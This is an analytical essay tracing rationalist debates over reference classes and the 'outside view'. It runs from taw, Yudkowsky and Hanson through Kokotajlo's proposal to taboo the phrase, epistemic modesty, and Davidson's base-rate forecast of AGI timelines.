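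A reader who gave cryonics about a 5 percent chance argued that, to show this was too high, taw would need evidence that similar forecasts come true less often than that. A record with no successes is weak evidence of this unless it is long. If each forecast in a class had a 5 percent chance of success, 20 in a row would fail 36 percent of the time, and it would take 59 straight failures to bring that figure below 5 percent. History surely contains 59 failed prophecies, but taw listed none in the post, and most prophets had no theory of how their new world would arrive, so their failures are weak evidence about forecasts that come with one.

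Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction. In the 2009 thread, a commenter argued that we would therefore see the same string of failures whether or not a catastrophe was coming. taw replied that most failed doomsayers had predicted mass suffering, from causes such as shortages of food, oil and phosphorus, several kinds of war, and pandemics. These would leave survivors to record them. That answers the objection for shortages and wars. But taw's list of disasters that failed to cause the predicted suffering included AIDS, which has killed tens of millions of people, so the size of a class of failed prophecies depends on who decides what counts as failure.

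Yudkowsky asked how often anyone had successfully predicted twenty years ahead by picking a convenient reference class and refusing to hear more. A reader replied that people had repeatedly expected the economy to stall because some resource was about to run out, such as coal in the 1890s, food in the 1960s and later oil. The details looked convincing each time, the reader argued, but anyone who had gone by other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly forecast growth of 2 to 3 percent a year.

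Yudkowsky replied that the reader had picked cases in which things turned out the same way as before. He asked what someone using the outside view would have predicted about nuclear weapons, the Moon landing or the internet. He thought people who had reasoned from the technology itself, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, had done better, although they should have been less confident. The reader answered that none of these had changed the long-run growth rate, so on this view unprecedented things do happen but have little effect.

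This is a better case for taw's conclusion than taw's own, because it relies on two centuries of measured growth rather than a loose collection of prophets. Its weakness is the starting date. Growth before 1800 was far slower, and the Industrial Revolution ended that older trend. The reader conceded that the Industrial Revolution was a better counterexample than anything on Yudkowsky's list.

### One event in three classes

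The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the reference class problem in 1949, in a passage quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014). In February 2010, Yudkowsky worked through the problem for self-improving AI in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He set taw's reference class beside Hanson's and then made up one of his own.

| Class | Past cases | What they had in common | Forecast for self-improving AI |
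|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a coming new world (taw) | The apocalypse of Daniel and many others | None came true | Nothing much happens |
| Jumps in growth (Hanson) | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | Growth sped up enormously | The whole economy speeds up |
| Changes in what does the optimizing (Yudkowsky) | Life emerging from nonliving matter, human design emerging from evolution | Earlier trends stopped being a guide | Anyone who expects things to go on as before looks foolish |

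"Optimizing" here means searching for things that work, which evolution does by selection and people do by thinking. Yudkowsky forecast that one AI would race ahead of everything else. He wrote that if this happened, people would compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare it to farming, and if nothing happened, to Daniel. Each class would seem the obvious choice only after the outcome was known.

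He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", a name that dates back at least to the 2009 thread. He suggested there that it happens because people form beliefs partly by intuition, and when they try to share an intuition, they point to cases that seem similar to them.

Yudkowsky offered his own class only to show how easy it is to pick one that suits a view, and it is the weakest of the three. It has two members, both chosen after he had formed his opinion. Hanson's class has only three speed-ups, while taw's is large but contains little that resembles a research program. A reader also noticed that the forecasts overlap. An economy that doubles every week or two is already close to the explosion Yudkowsky expected, and the remaining question was whether one project or the whole world would produce it. Another reader thought this was the most important difference, because competition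 would restrain many participants but not a lone winner.

One commenter in the 2009 thread gave the simpler example of meeting a bear, which could be classed with land mammals, most of which are harmless, or with carnivorous predators, most of which are dangerous. taw joked that most carnivorous predators are probably tiny insects, which makes that class the safer one, and that "animals bigger than me" would be a better choice. People agree about bears because they know what size, teeth and claws can do, and they use this small causal model to choose the class.

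The same thread contained two proposals for using several classes at once. One was to take only the cases that belong to all of them, which for the bear would be large, meat-eating land mammals. This works when there are plenty of cases, but no past event was a prophesied new world, a jump in growth and a change in what does the optimizing all at once. The other was to start from one base rate and adjust it for membership in each further class, with a discount for overlap. Suppose that being a predator and being larger than a person each make an animal ten times more likely to be dangerous. An animal that is both is a hundred times more likely to be dangerous if the two facts are independent, and less than that if they overlap. You could measure these factors and their overlap for animals, but nobody had the numbers for AI.

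### The homework data without the labels

Yudkowsky recommended dropping the words "inside view" and "outside view" and writing down what you actually know. He illustrated this with made-up records about homework, like those from the experiments. In January 2009, a student plans to finish 10 days before the deadline and finishes 1 day before. The next month, the same student plans to finish 9 days early and finishes 2 days early. Well over a hundred similar cases follow. In another hundred or so, picturing the details of the work only made students more optimistic.

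A new student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early and actually finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. You predict 1 day, and when the student starts to explain why this time is different, you offer a bet. The records support your prediction. They also support ignoring the explanation, because they show that such explanations make forecasts worse.

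For AI, the bare facts were the dates and doubling times of Hanson's growth modes. Yudkowsky found the extrapolation interesting but didn't believe it, because the cases were too far apart. He objected more strongly to Hanson's warning that readers shouldn't adjust the estimate in response to arguments about how self-improving AI would work. The evidence for that warning was again the experiments on homework and Christmas shopping, which show that students shouldn't trust their plans for an essay, not that an economist should ignore arguments about a new kind of machine.

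This is the strongest part of the essay, but homework wasn't the only evidence. A reader pointed to Philip Tetlock's earlier research, in which simple formulas generally beat experts at predicting politics and foreign affairs, and experts committed to one big theory did especially badly. Yudkowsky, who hadn't read Tetlock's book, said he wasn't surprised that such experts did badly, because their incentives were terrible, and he suspected that somebody had built the formulas after the fact. With Tetlock's later tournaments, the evidence for the outside view extends well beyond homework, but it doesn't cover machines that nobody has built.

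Yudkowsky decided where the method applies with a test he had been refining since 2005. That year he said that you have an outside view when you can look up a paper, or ask an expert, and learn what happened the last dozen times somebody tried pretty much the same thing. In January 2010 he made this more exact by requiring that the new case differ from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. The February essay added that similar forces must be at work in all the cases, and compared a good forecast to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already produced many.

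You can write the main condition as an inequality. Let d(a, b) measure how unlike two cases are. A new case x passes if its average distance from the past cases, d(x, cᵢ), is no greater than the average distance between the past cases, d(cᵢ, cⱼ). One reader of Yudkowsky's essay explained the idea with face recognition. If a new photograph falls in the middle of a large cluster of pictures of Jack, it's safe to say it shows Jack, but you shouldn't guess if it falls equally far from Susan, Laura and Katherine.

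A commenter on taw's post had already suggested that the method works because grouping things by visible features usually also groups them by hidden ones, which determine what happens next. A case inside the group probably shares those hidden features, but a case outside it may not.

The test needs a measure of unlikeness, and nobody supplied one. It is also easier to pass when the past cases differ widely. Animal brains and factories are so different that AI may be no further from Hanson's cases than those cases are from each other. Yudkowsky's own class has this problem to a greater degree, because almost anything is closer to the origin of life than human engineering is. Read literally, the test lets in the comparisons Yudkowsky wanted to keep out. It depends mostly on the condition about similar forces, which can't be checked without some idea of what the forces are.

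Failing the test also doesn't show what to do instead. One reader said that forecasters with too few examples should drop the outside view, and another replied that they then probably have too little data for any other kind of reasoning. Smart people's predictions have a terrible record, and most of them had reasons that looked good to them. Yudkowsky's alternative was the weak inside view, which he used to predict, for example, that some AI will eventually improve itself explosively. In the 2009 thread, taw had asked for any evidence that such predictions beat chance, and nobody gave any.

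In the same thread, Hanson proposed collecting past disputes, recording which style of argument each side used, and counting how often each style had been right. Yudkowsky expected the outside view to become steadily less accurate as cases became less alike, until careful causal reasoning overtook it. But he saw that either side could easily rig the count. Fans of the outside view could choose a class after the fact and credit the method with the right answer, and fans of causal models could pick out the one person in a crowd who had guessed right. Famous disputes would also overrepresent surprises. He wanted both sides to state their expectations before anyone looked, but neither he nor Hanson did the study.

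### Was Hanson trying to end the argument?

Yudkowsky used "conversation halter" to mean an argument that aims to stop debate and implies some penalty for anyone who continues. He accepted that people should sometimes stop, for example when replicated experiments have settled the exact question. But he objected to Hanson's 2008 post on growth, which had said that people prefer the inside view because it shows off their knowledge. He complained that this put anyone who went on to discuss how AI might work under suspicion of vanity from the start.

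Hanson thought this was unfair. He had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, had offered a lot more than one projection, and had kept discussing the subject long after June 2008. He added that many kinds of argument tend to be weak, and that someone who points this out isn't trying to end a conversation. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson didn't usually try to end conversations, but insisted that the 2008 post had done so, and that taw's was more blatant. A reader defended Hanson by distinguishing between refusing to hear an argument and predicting that it will be poor. Yudkowsky replied that being allowed to discuss an argument hardly helps if people lose prestige for relying on it.

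Hanson was clearly willing to argue, since he had debated Yudkowsky for weeks, at book length. But his remark about showing off was a claim about motives, and it gave no reason to think any particular argument about AI was wrong.

Hanson's other answer advanced the discussion more. He agreed that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and he explained it in terms of abstractions, the simplified concepts people use to describe a case. Outside views rely on surface features that have proved useful in many settings, while inside views rely on concepts about a thing's internal workings and on longer chains of inference. A doubling time is close to the surface, while "intelligence" and "self-improving" are further inside. Hanson cared about how well grounded each concept is, and he asked Yudkowsky what those two concepts leave out and how well other people had done with them.

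Yudkowsky did not object to that, but he asked what should happen if Hanson simply declared his own concepts closer to the surface and therefore better. He preferred to list the underlying events without labels and ask how much we can learn from them about AI. The two procedures work well together, since you can list the events and then check how the concepts you use to connect them have performed. Neither man carried them out in the thread.

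Hanson and Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when they discussed whether aliens advanced enough to harm us would be peaceful. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky answered that you could as easily use stars as the class, note that almost none have been consumed for energy, and conclude that any aliens nearby are environmentalists. Or you could plot how contacts became more peaceful as technology improved, and extend the line to extremely peaceful aliens. Hanson accepted the stars as weak evidence. Yudkowsky thought that people in such cases search for a class that supports what they already think, and that calling the result an outside view hides the search. His examples showed that this is easy to do, though not that Hanson had done it.

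### The three marks of reference class tennis

In 2012 Yudkowsky used the charge against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had criticized the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting what he called tool AI, which gives advice and leaves people to act on it. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far less complex than the human brain. He said that even the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and that its recommendations would be much harder to explain than a Google Maps route.

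When readers questioned the charge, Yudkowsky listed three marks of reference class tennis:

1. There are many possible classes, and each participant has a different favorite.
2. The new case is obviously more unlike the past cases than they are unlike each other, if they form a natural group at all.
3. The person citing the class does so in a way that tries to shut down any reply.

He thought Karnofsky's argument plainly had the first mark. He would argue strongly that it also had the second, but he called this a legitimate point of dispute. He saw only small and forgivable traces of the third.

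The first mark, having many possible classes, proves little, because by Reichenbach's account this is true of any event. The third concerns manners, and a rude forecaster may still be right. That leaves the second, which is the similarity test again and has the same problem of how to measure difference. Karnofsky could have answered that advanced AI is still software, and that Google Maps, a spreadsheet and a chess program are already very different from each other.

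One commenter said that Yudkowsky had won reference class tennis while pretending not to play, by putting AI in the class of things that people understand best by discussing details and ignoring similar cases. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic "atheism is a religion, and bald is a hair color." The joke is a good answer to the idea that every method is secretly a reference class. But reasoning from details is still a choice of method, and it's fair to ask, as Plato did in Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue, how well that choice has gone for others who made it.

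Another objection was that if reference class tennis is defined to include using a bad comparison to silence people, then anyone who does it is wrong by definition, and anyone who uses reference classes well is doing something else. Karnofsky had taken the phrase more neutrally. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky seemed to disagree about how best to do it and how useful it could be, which makes no sense if the term means a blunder. The commenter who raised the objection had usually sided with Yudkowsky against the outside view and had liked the phrase, but now expected to use it less. The commenter also felt tempted to reason that Yudkowsky is nearly always right in such arguments and so is probably right this time, which is itself an argument from a reference class.

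That objection is correct about the label, because someone who says "you're playing reference class tennis" still has to show that the comparison is bad, and the label adds nothing once they have. As for tool AI, developers later built both chatbots that mostly answer questions and agents that act for their users, so the record of earlier advice-giving software wouldn't have given anyone reason to expect both.

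### The same bag

Yudkowsky restated the similarity test in 2021, in a comment on Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal to stop saying "outside view." He wrote that if the new case is further from the past cases than they are from each other, the method is "analogy" and not the outside view. The experiments had people draw again from "really actually the same bag," such as this year's Christmas shopping and last year's. He said that when superforecasters extrapolate well, they extend a line that has been straight for twenty years by another five, rather than picking five historical events that ended alike and predicting that a sixth will too.

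A commenter replied that this is a difference of degree. Saying that 2021 comes from the same distribution as 2011 to 2020 is already a judgment, though a much easier one than any about AI. You also have to decide whether to count the last ten years, every year since you grew up, or your whole life. Someone whose first child was born in October would be unwise to predict this year's Christmas shopping from the past ten years. The commenter agreed that people misuse the outside view to reach the answers they want, but doubted that it is easier to misuse in this way than other methods.

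The reply is right that nothing marks a past case as belonging to the same reference class. Yudkowsky's practical advice still holds, since confidence should fall as the comparison gets looser, but there is no sharp line between cases where the outside view has authority and cases where it has none. Hanson had said much the same in 2010 when he called the inside and outside views a continuum.

By then the phrase had spread. LessWrong lists about two dozen later posts and comments, dated March 2010 to August 2025, that link to *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Their subjects include AI takeoff, programming languages and the credibility of US health officials. Some people have made the charge where it didn't fit. In one discussion, a commenter complained of reference class tennis over whose judgment to trust, and the other party replied that he had criticized a specific post for specific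 reasons and hadn't appealed to any reference class.

*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025), a LessWrong post, applied the idea to career advice. It argued that AI is making people's personal base rates obsolete, so the record of people who tried to launch a programming language or a company without AI is a misleading guide to whether you can do it now. You can still fail completely, but the best outcomes are far better, and work that would have taken a lifetime in 2015 might take months. The post concluded that people should quickly become more ambitious, before AI can do the work without them.

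The post's premise is reasonable, since new tools change the causes of outcomes, and old records then deserve less weight. But it moves the lone language designer into the class of designers with a team of tireless engineers without giving figures on how those designers fare. Kahneman's textbook team could similarly have said that they were unusually well organized. A mathematics researcher in his twenties commented that AI sped up his work by 1.25 times at best, and asked for examples of people who had managed five times or more. AI has become far better at mathematics since then, so his number is out of date, but it was the kind of evidence the post needed. People who already use AI are a good reference class, and someone could count how many of their projects succeed.

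## Kokotajlo's proposal to stop saying "outside view", 2021

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who was working for the research group AI Impacts, urged people who forecast AI to use the outside view much more. In 2021 he asked rationalists to stop saying "outside view". He still liked reference classes, but he complained that people now used the phrase for so many kinds of reasoning that nobody could tell what a forecast was based on. These included deferring to other people's opinions, which rationalists had argued about in 2017.

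### The 2017 argument over modesty

In late 2017 Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book about when you can expect to do better than experts and institutions. One chapter, *Blind Empiricism*, criticized people who distrust theories so much that they go only by past results. Yudkowsky still recommended the outside view for Christmas shopping, but he wrote that in many contexts it "simply can't compete with a good theory," in a passage Kokotajlo later quoted for AI Impacts.

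The next chapter, "Against Modest Epistemology," criticized a broader habit. Modest people, in Yudkowsky's sense, assume that their judgment can't be better than other people's, so no argument they come across could justify disagreeing with the experts. He added a dialogue, *Hero Licensing* (2017), set in 2010, when he was writing a Harry Potter fan fiction. Another character thinks it's arrogant of him to expect a success that few fan fiction writers have. The story did become very popular, but Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew that.

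Gregory Lewis, a doctor studying the risk of biological catastrophes, posted *In defence of epistemic modesty* in 2017, two weeks before "Blind Empiricism" came out. He argued that on almost any question, your own opinion should count for no more than that of any other person equally well placed to judge.

Suppose that Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have heard all of each other's arguments, and Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak while Beatrice is 40 percent sure. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60 percent, because over thousands of such disagreements, averaging would do better than always siding with Adam or always with Beatrice. Lewis concluded that Adam and Beatrice should say 60 percent too. If Adam moves back toward 80 because he still finds the shape of the leaves convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they are the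 reason he said 80.

Averaging more people's guesses reduces the error further. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses has a tenth of the typical error of one guess. But people who learned from the same teachers or read the same blogs make some of the same mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.25, the average of even an enormous crowd has about half the typical error of one guess. Lewis accepted that shared sources weaken a consensus, and for this reason he gave less weight to the number of people who believe in God.

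A bigger difficulty is deciding whose opinions to average. Lewis imagined someone in the early 1940s asking whether there would soon be bombs vastly more powerful than any before. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Preferring the physicists requires seeing that the question is really about physics, which Lewis admitted starts to look like the inside view. He suggested checking whether either group had persuaded the other, or what somebody with access to both had decided. The American and German governments had both acted on the physicists' opinion. Choosing a group of experts raises the same problem as choosing a reference class of past events. The choice is at least as hard for AI, because there is no agreed set of experts on what happens after AGI.

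Lewis's most useful suggestion was to keep two numbers, your credence "by my lights" and your credence after allowing for what others think, and to publish the first. Suppose Adam thinks 80 percent and Beatrice thinks 40, but Beatrice announces 60 after averaging her view with Adam's. If Charlie, who privately thinks 40, averages his view with the two announced numbers, he gets 60. The average of the three original opinions is 53. Charlie's number is higher because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. AI forecasters read each other constantly, so they can easily make this mistake.

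The AI researcher Richard Ngo had independently made very similar points in *Epistemic modesty* (2017). On LessWrong, where Lewis wrote as Thrasymachus, one commenter worried that readers would think Yudkowsky was attacking only Lewis's strong version of modesty.

In Lewis's example, Adam's "outside view" evidence is Beatrice's opinion, with no group of past cases or base rate behind it. Her opinion may be good evidence, but the experiments on homework and Christmas shopping don't support relying on it, because nobody in them was deferring to anyone.

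### What Kokotajlo changed his mind about

Kokotajlo's 2019 post for AI Impacts reviewed Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. He relied on the tournaments of 2011 to 2015 and on a smaller one, run from 1987 to 2003, in which simply extending each case's recent trend beat all of the human experts. He acknowledged Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell toward chance by five years out. But people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others, so Kokotajlo thought the tournaments had uncovered general skills. He concluded that AI Impacts should be using the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined."

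He quoted that sentence two years later, in June 2021, to explain what he no longer believed. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) opens with an unnamed person's remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, so any attempt to understand it must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work much better if we had seen many takeoffs.

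A reader defended the remark, arguing that without any examples of takeoff we have no tested model of it either, so loosely similar cases may be the best we have. Kokotajlo answered that causal models often work in completely new situations, citing the Moon landing, as Yudkowsky had in 2008. But engineers understood the parts of a Moon rocket much better than anyone understood AGI in 2021.

The word "taboo" in his title is rationalist jargon. To taboo a word is to go on talking without it or its synonyms, so that you have to say what you mean. Yudkowsky took the name from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Suppose two people disagree about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. If they can't use the word "sound," one says that the air vibrates, the other says that nobody hears anything, and they find that they agree.

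### The two lists

Kokotajlo listed the kinds of reasoning he had heard people call the outside view or the inside view, based on what he called fuzzy memories of hundreds of conversations.

| Kind of reasoning | What people called it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Outside view | Counting how often similar events have happened |
| Trend extrapolation | Outside view | Dating AGI by extending the growth of the world economy |
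| "Foxy" aggregation | Outside view | Using several methods and averaging them with weights chosen by intuition |
| Bias correction | Outside view | Moving your date for AGI later because people who expect it soon are overrepresented around you |
| Deference to the many | Outside view | Trusting surveys of experts, markets or conventional wisdom |
| Anti-weirdness heuristic | Outside view | Doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction |
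| Priors | Outside view | Calling something unlikely from the start, sometimes on intuition alone |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines | Both | Estimating when AGI will be affordable from the computing power it may need |
| Gears-level model | Inside view | Explaining why a certain design, trained on enough text, should become generally intelligent |
| Any model at all | Inside view | Treating AI progress as a function of computing power and time |
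| Deference to the few | Inside view | Trusting the people whose judgment you respect most |
| Detailed imagining | Inside view | Picturing a much larger version of today's AI and guessing what it could do |
| Trend extrapolation with a reason | Inside view | Extending the trend in computing power because you think it drives AI progress |
| Subject matter expertise | Inside view | Judging from experience in, for example, computational neuroscience |

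Cotra's model is on both lists because the labels are relative. Kokotajlo said it is an inside view compared with extending a graph of economic growth, and an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Deference and trend extrapolation are also on both lists. Deference counts as an outside view when it is to many people and an inside view when it is to few.

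The lists come from one person's memory, so they are better evidence that the phrase had spread than of how often people used each sense. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about 20 percent of uses involved reference classes.

### Three complaints

Kokotajlo's simplest complaint was that the term was vague. When people told him that something seemed unlikely on the outside view, he had to ask what they meant. Sometimes they had a reference class and a dataset, as the researcher Tom Davidson did in his work on AI timelines. Other times they only meant that the idea sounded weird.

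He also thought that people were using a forecasting method they wrongly believed Tetlock recommended. They took some outside views, added some inside views if they felt expert enough, and averaged everything using intuitive weights. Kokotajlo admitted that he had sometimes done this himself until recently. A reader pointed out that this method didn't look very different from Tetlock's advice, which is to start from the outside view and then adjust it using the inside view.

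Kokotajlo replied that Tetlock tells everybody, not only experts, to adjust. Good forecasters begin by breaking a question into parts, which requires some idea of how the thing works. They look for a base rate for each part, adjust it cautiously, then start again from another angle. They combine estimates only at the end. In another exchange, he said that sorting methods into outside and inside before averaging them was probably no better than sorting them any other way. He expected either to beat pure intuition, because both make you think about the question for longer. He conceded that he shouldn't have called the recipe "bogus," since it was overrated but not the worst method available.

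His most serious complaint was that people were using the good reputation the outside view had earned in experiments and tournaments to support methods nobody had tested there. In his example of bias correction, someone says that rationalists are biased toward expecting AGI soon, and adds some years to their forecast "in accordance with the outside view." But the number of years comes from intuition, and the person hasn't looked for biases in the other direction. The psychologists' students who corrected their optimism had used a record of when they finished past assignments to decide how far to adjust. In 2021 there was no similar record to check AGI forecasts against.

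This complaint also applies to arguments that do name a reference class, such as Hanson's three jumps in growth or taw's failed prophecies, because the tournaments didn't test forecasts of that kind either. After Yudkowsky commented on the post, Kokotajlo recognized this and added "analogy" to his list of recommended terms, for comparisons with fewer cases or looser similarities.

### One sentence, rewritten

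Suppose that someone in 2021 says, "On the outside view, AGI before 2040 is unlikely." In the vocabulary Kokotajlo recommended, they would have to say something more like one of these:

- **Reference class forecasting:** "Researchers once said that 40 other technologies were twenty years away, and 6 of them arrived in time, so I start at 15 percent." (These numbers are invented.)
- **Deference:** "Most AI researchers in the surveys expect it later, and I'm going along with them."
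- **Bias correction:** "My model says 2035, but my friends and I are excited about AI, so I'm adding ten years."
- **Anti-weirdness heuristic:** "It sounds like science fiction to me."

You can now ask how the speaker chose the 40 technologies, whether AI researchers forecast well, or why the correction is ten years and not two. You can ask much less about the science fiction remark, but you could easily miss this if the speaker calls it the outside view.

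Yudkowsky doubted that the change would help. He predicted that people would relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting," because they could still choose a class that gave the answer they wanted and claim the authority of superforecasters. Kokotajlo replied that the term "reference class" at least prompts people to ask which class, and why that one is best. That seems right, although people had been asking Hanson and taw those questions for years without settling anything.

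### Is there a real distinction after all?

The strongest criticism came a little over a year later, when LessWrong's users reviewed the posts of 2021. Alex Altair, one of three people who reviewed Kokotajlo's post, called it reasonable and well written but far too absolute. Altair had often made better predictions by remembering to take the outside view, and thought many of the uses on Kokotajlo's lists were valid. Altair argued that people also misuse "truth," "entropy" and "capitalism," yet those words still refer to something real. Altair also said that Kokotajlo had misunderstood tabooing, which means giving up a word temporarily to remember why the concept was needed, and then using the word again.

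Altair wanted milder advice, which was that people should consider whether they could say something more specific before saying "outside view," and consider asking what others mean when they say it. As Altair remembered it, conversations had tended to go worse when people brought up the slogan "taboo the outside view."

Kokotajlo thought the milder version was very sensible but stood by his own. He said the disagreement was about what happens in practice. Other people had told him that the taboo helped, so he asked Altair for examples of harm, as did another commenter who had never seen anyone use the slogan. When a commenter asked why anyone would choose the general term over a specific one, Kokotajlo answered that it would save time if it picked out a natural category and people shared an understanding of it. He doubted that "outside view" met either condition.

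Altair's comparison with "entropy" is weaker than it looks, because you can point someone who misuses that word to a textbook definition. "Outside view" also had one, in Kahneman and Lovallo's work, but Altair didn't want to return to it, thinking the real distinction was broader than reference class forecasting. Altair therefore needed a different definition, and the review doesn't give one.

Another reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's argument about growth modes an outside view overstated its strength, but had kept using both terms anyway. This reviewer saw the items on the outside list as ways of looking at patterns and those on the inside list as ways of looking at mechanisms. The reviewer didn't take "outside" to mean better or scientifically proven, and found the labels useful for keeping track of what an argument was meant to do.

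This works for most of the table. Extending a graph relies on a pattern, while explaining why text should teach a machine to think relies on a mechanism. It works less well for deferring to a few trusted friends, which is on the inside list but requires no knowledge of mechanisms. Kokotajlo had expected this kind of objection. He accepted in the post that something might connect the items on each list, but thought he could rearrange them into several new pairs of lists that made at least as much sense. In the discussion under Altair's review, he added that there was no good evidence that whatever connected them mattered for accurate forecasting.

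The tournament results give him some support. Training in scenarios and causes improved forecasts about as much as training in probability and base rates, so knowing whether a method is inside-view or outside-view doesn't tell you how far to trust it. But the results don't contradict the second reviewer, who claimed only that the distinction helps to describe arguments.

### Insects

A third defender of the phrase, commenting soon after the post appeared, said that people usually made clear which outside view they meant. The commenter suggested saying "*an* outside view" instead of "the outside view," so that nobody would think there was only one. The commenter also feared that people who gave up bad outside views would replace them with worse inside views, and gave an example about AI.

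Some people had argued that AI reached roughly insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched the computing power of insect brains. If so, AI might reach human intelligence when computers match human brains, which could be soon. The commenter thought people had been too quick to believe this. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared AI to insects in a 1988 book, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had been at about insect level in the 1970s. In the 1990s Rodney Brooks built a research program on getting robots to that level first. Because people had compared very different machines to insects over several decades, any new comparison of this kind should be treated with suspicion.

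Another reader replied that Bostrom's remark might just have been a quip meaning "pretty dumb." The reader also noted that Bostrom's larger point, that early AI failed because computers were too small, had turned out to be a very good call. The commenter accepted that the remark might not have been serious, and that a careful comparison with real insects would deserve more trust than the old impressions.

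I think this example favors reference classes more than most of those in the dispute over AI, because the class consists of several people making nearly the same judgment about the same kind of thing. The class gives a good reason to doubt the comparison with insects, but much less reason to doubt that more computing power would produce much better AI. Someone who used the class to dismiss the whole argument would have been wrong about computing power, because neural networks have since improved enormously as developers trained them with more of it.

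### Did people stop saying it?

Readers liked the post. It has 348 points on LessWrong, and *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* ranks it sixteenth of the 149 posts with at least one review. But only 238 people voted, and they were judging whether a post was good or important, so voting for it did not commit them to changing how they talked. One reviewer had heard people cite it in conversation, possibly more than any other 2021 post that was not about AI, and said that citing it immediately improved the discussion. Altair remembered the opposite. Kokotajlo suggested that a poll would be the ideal way to find out whether people had overdone the taboo, but the thread contains only these recollections.

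People still link to the post. LessWrong's page for it lists 26 posts and comments that do, excluding duplicates. Seven are from the second half of 2021, four from 2022, five from 2023, four from 2024, two from 2025 and four from the first half of 2026. The recent ones include an April 2025 comment in a discussion of how long a task AI can complete, a December 2025 update from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, a January 2026 reply to a blogger who was less worried about AI, and a June 2026 post against quoting a single probability of doom. A few links a year is not much for a large forum. They show that some people remembered the argument, but not whether everyone else stopped using the phrase.

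There are clearer signs that they didn't. The effective altruism movement overlaps heavily with the rationalists, and its discussion site, the EA Forum, has a topic page that keeps both terms in its title, *Inside vs. outside view*. The page defines them much as Kahneman did, then gives two further meanings. One contrasts what you conclude on your own with what you conclude after considering other people's opinions, as Lewis did. The other contrasts how a problem looks to the person who has it with how it looks to an observer. The page mentions that "some have proposed" avoiding the terms.

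"Inside view" may have gained ground as a term of praise. By early 2022, newcomers to AI safety were being told they needed to "form an inside view," meaning a chain of reasoning they could defend without deferring to anyone. One of them, by then a researcher at Anthropic, recalled that this advice had caused a lot of anxiety and nearly put him off the field. He described a general feeling among rationalists that inside views were good and outside views were bad, though this is only one person's impression of the community's attitude.

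The best-known writers didn't all move in that direction. Yudkowsky had already rejected the outside view for AI in 2005, while arguing with Hanson on the extropy-chat mailing list, so his 2017 book and 2021 comment aren't signs of a change. Kokotajlo did change, but less than his title suggests. He stopped recommending the outside view as a general remedy, but insisted that he loved reference classes and that every method on both lists had its uses, even the anti-weirdness heuristic. Altair, the second reviewer and the commenter with the insects kept defending the distinction. The record shows that one prominent forecaster became more careful with a phrase and that many readers approved of his reasons, but not that rationalists as a group trusted reference classes less in 2026 than in 2019.

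## Estimating when AGI arrives from base rates and from brain compute, 2020 to 2021

Tom Davidson, whom Kokotajlo had cited as someone with a reference class and a dataset, worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. In 2021 he published the most careful attempt up to then to forecast AGI from base rates. The year before, his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose model Kokotajlo put on both of his lists, had drafted a forecast that started instead from how much computing power a human-like mind might need.

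### The rule of succession

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks you to imagine that you went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year you learn how much work and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson then asks how likely you should think it is that AGI arrives by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignores everything about how AI works and how good it has become.

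Davidson started with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it rose on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if you had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson counted each year without AGI as a failure, 64 of them up to the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about 20 percent by the end of 2036.

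Davidson thought this was far too high, because the rule starts out extremely optimistic. Before any evidence comes in, it gives AI researchers a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance in their first ten. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting months instead of years raises the chance for the first ten years to 99 percent.

His solution was to replace the starting value of one half with a lower one, which he called the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next try is

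1/(N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes," which determines how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1. With v = 1, the chance of success within the first N − 1 years is 50 percent.

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/300 and you are making the forecast at the start of 2022, after 65 failed years. The chance of AGI that year is 1/(300 + 65), or 1/365. The chance of another failure is 364/365, then 365/366 the year after, and so on up to 378/379 in 2036, the fifteenth year. These fractions multiply to 364/379, so the chance that AGI arrives in those fifteen years is 15/379, or 4.0 percent. Davidson started a year earlier, with 64 failures and sixteen years to go, and got 16/379, or the 4.2 percent in his report.

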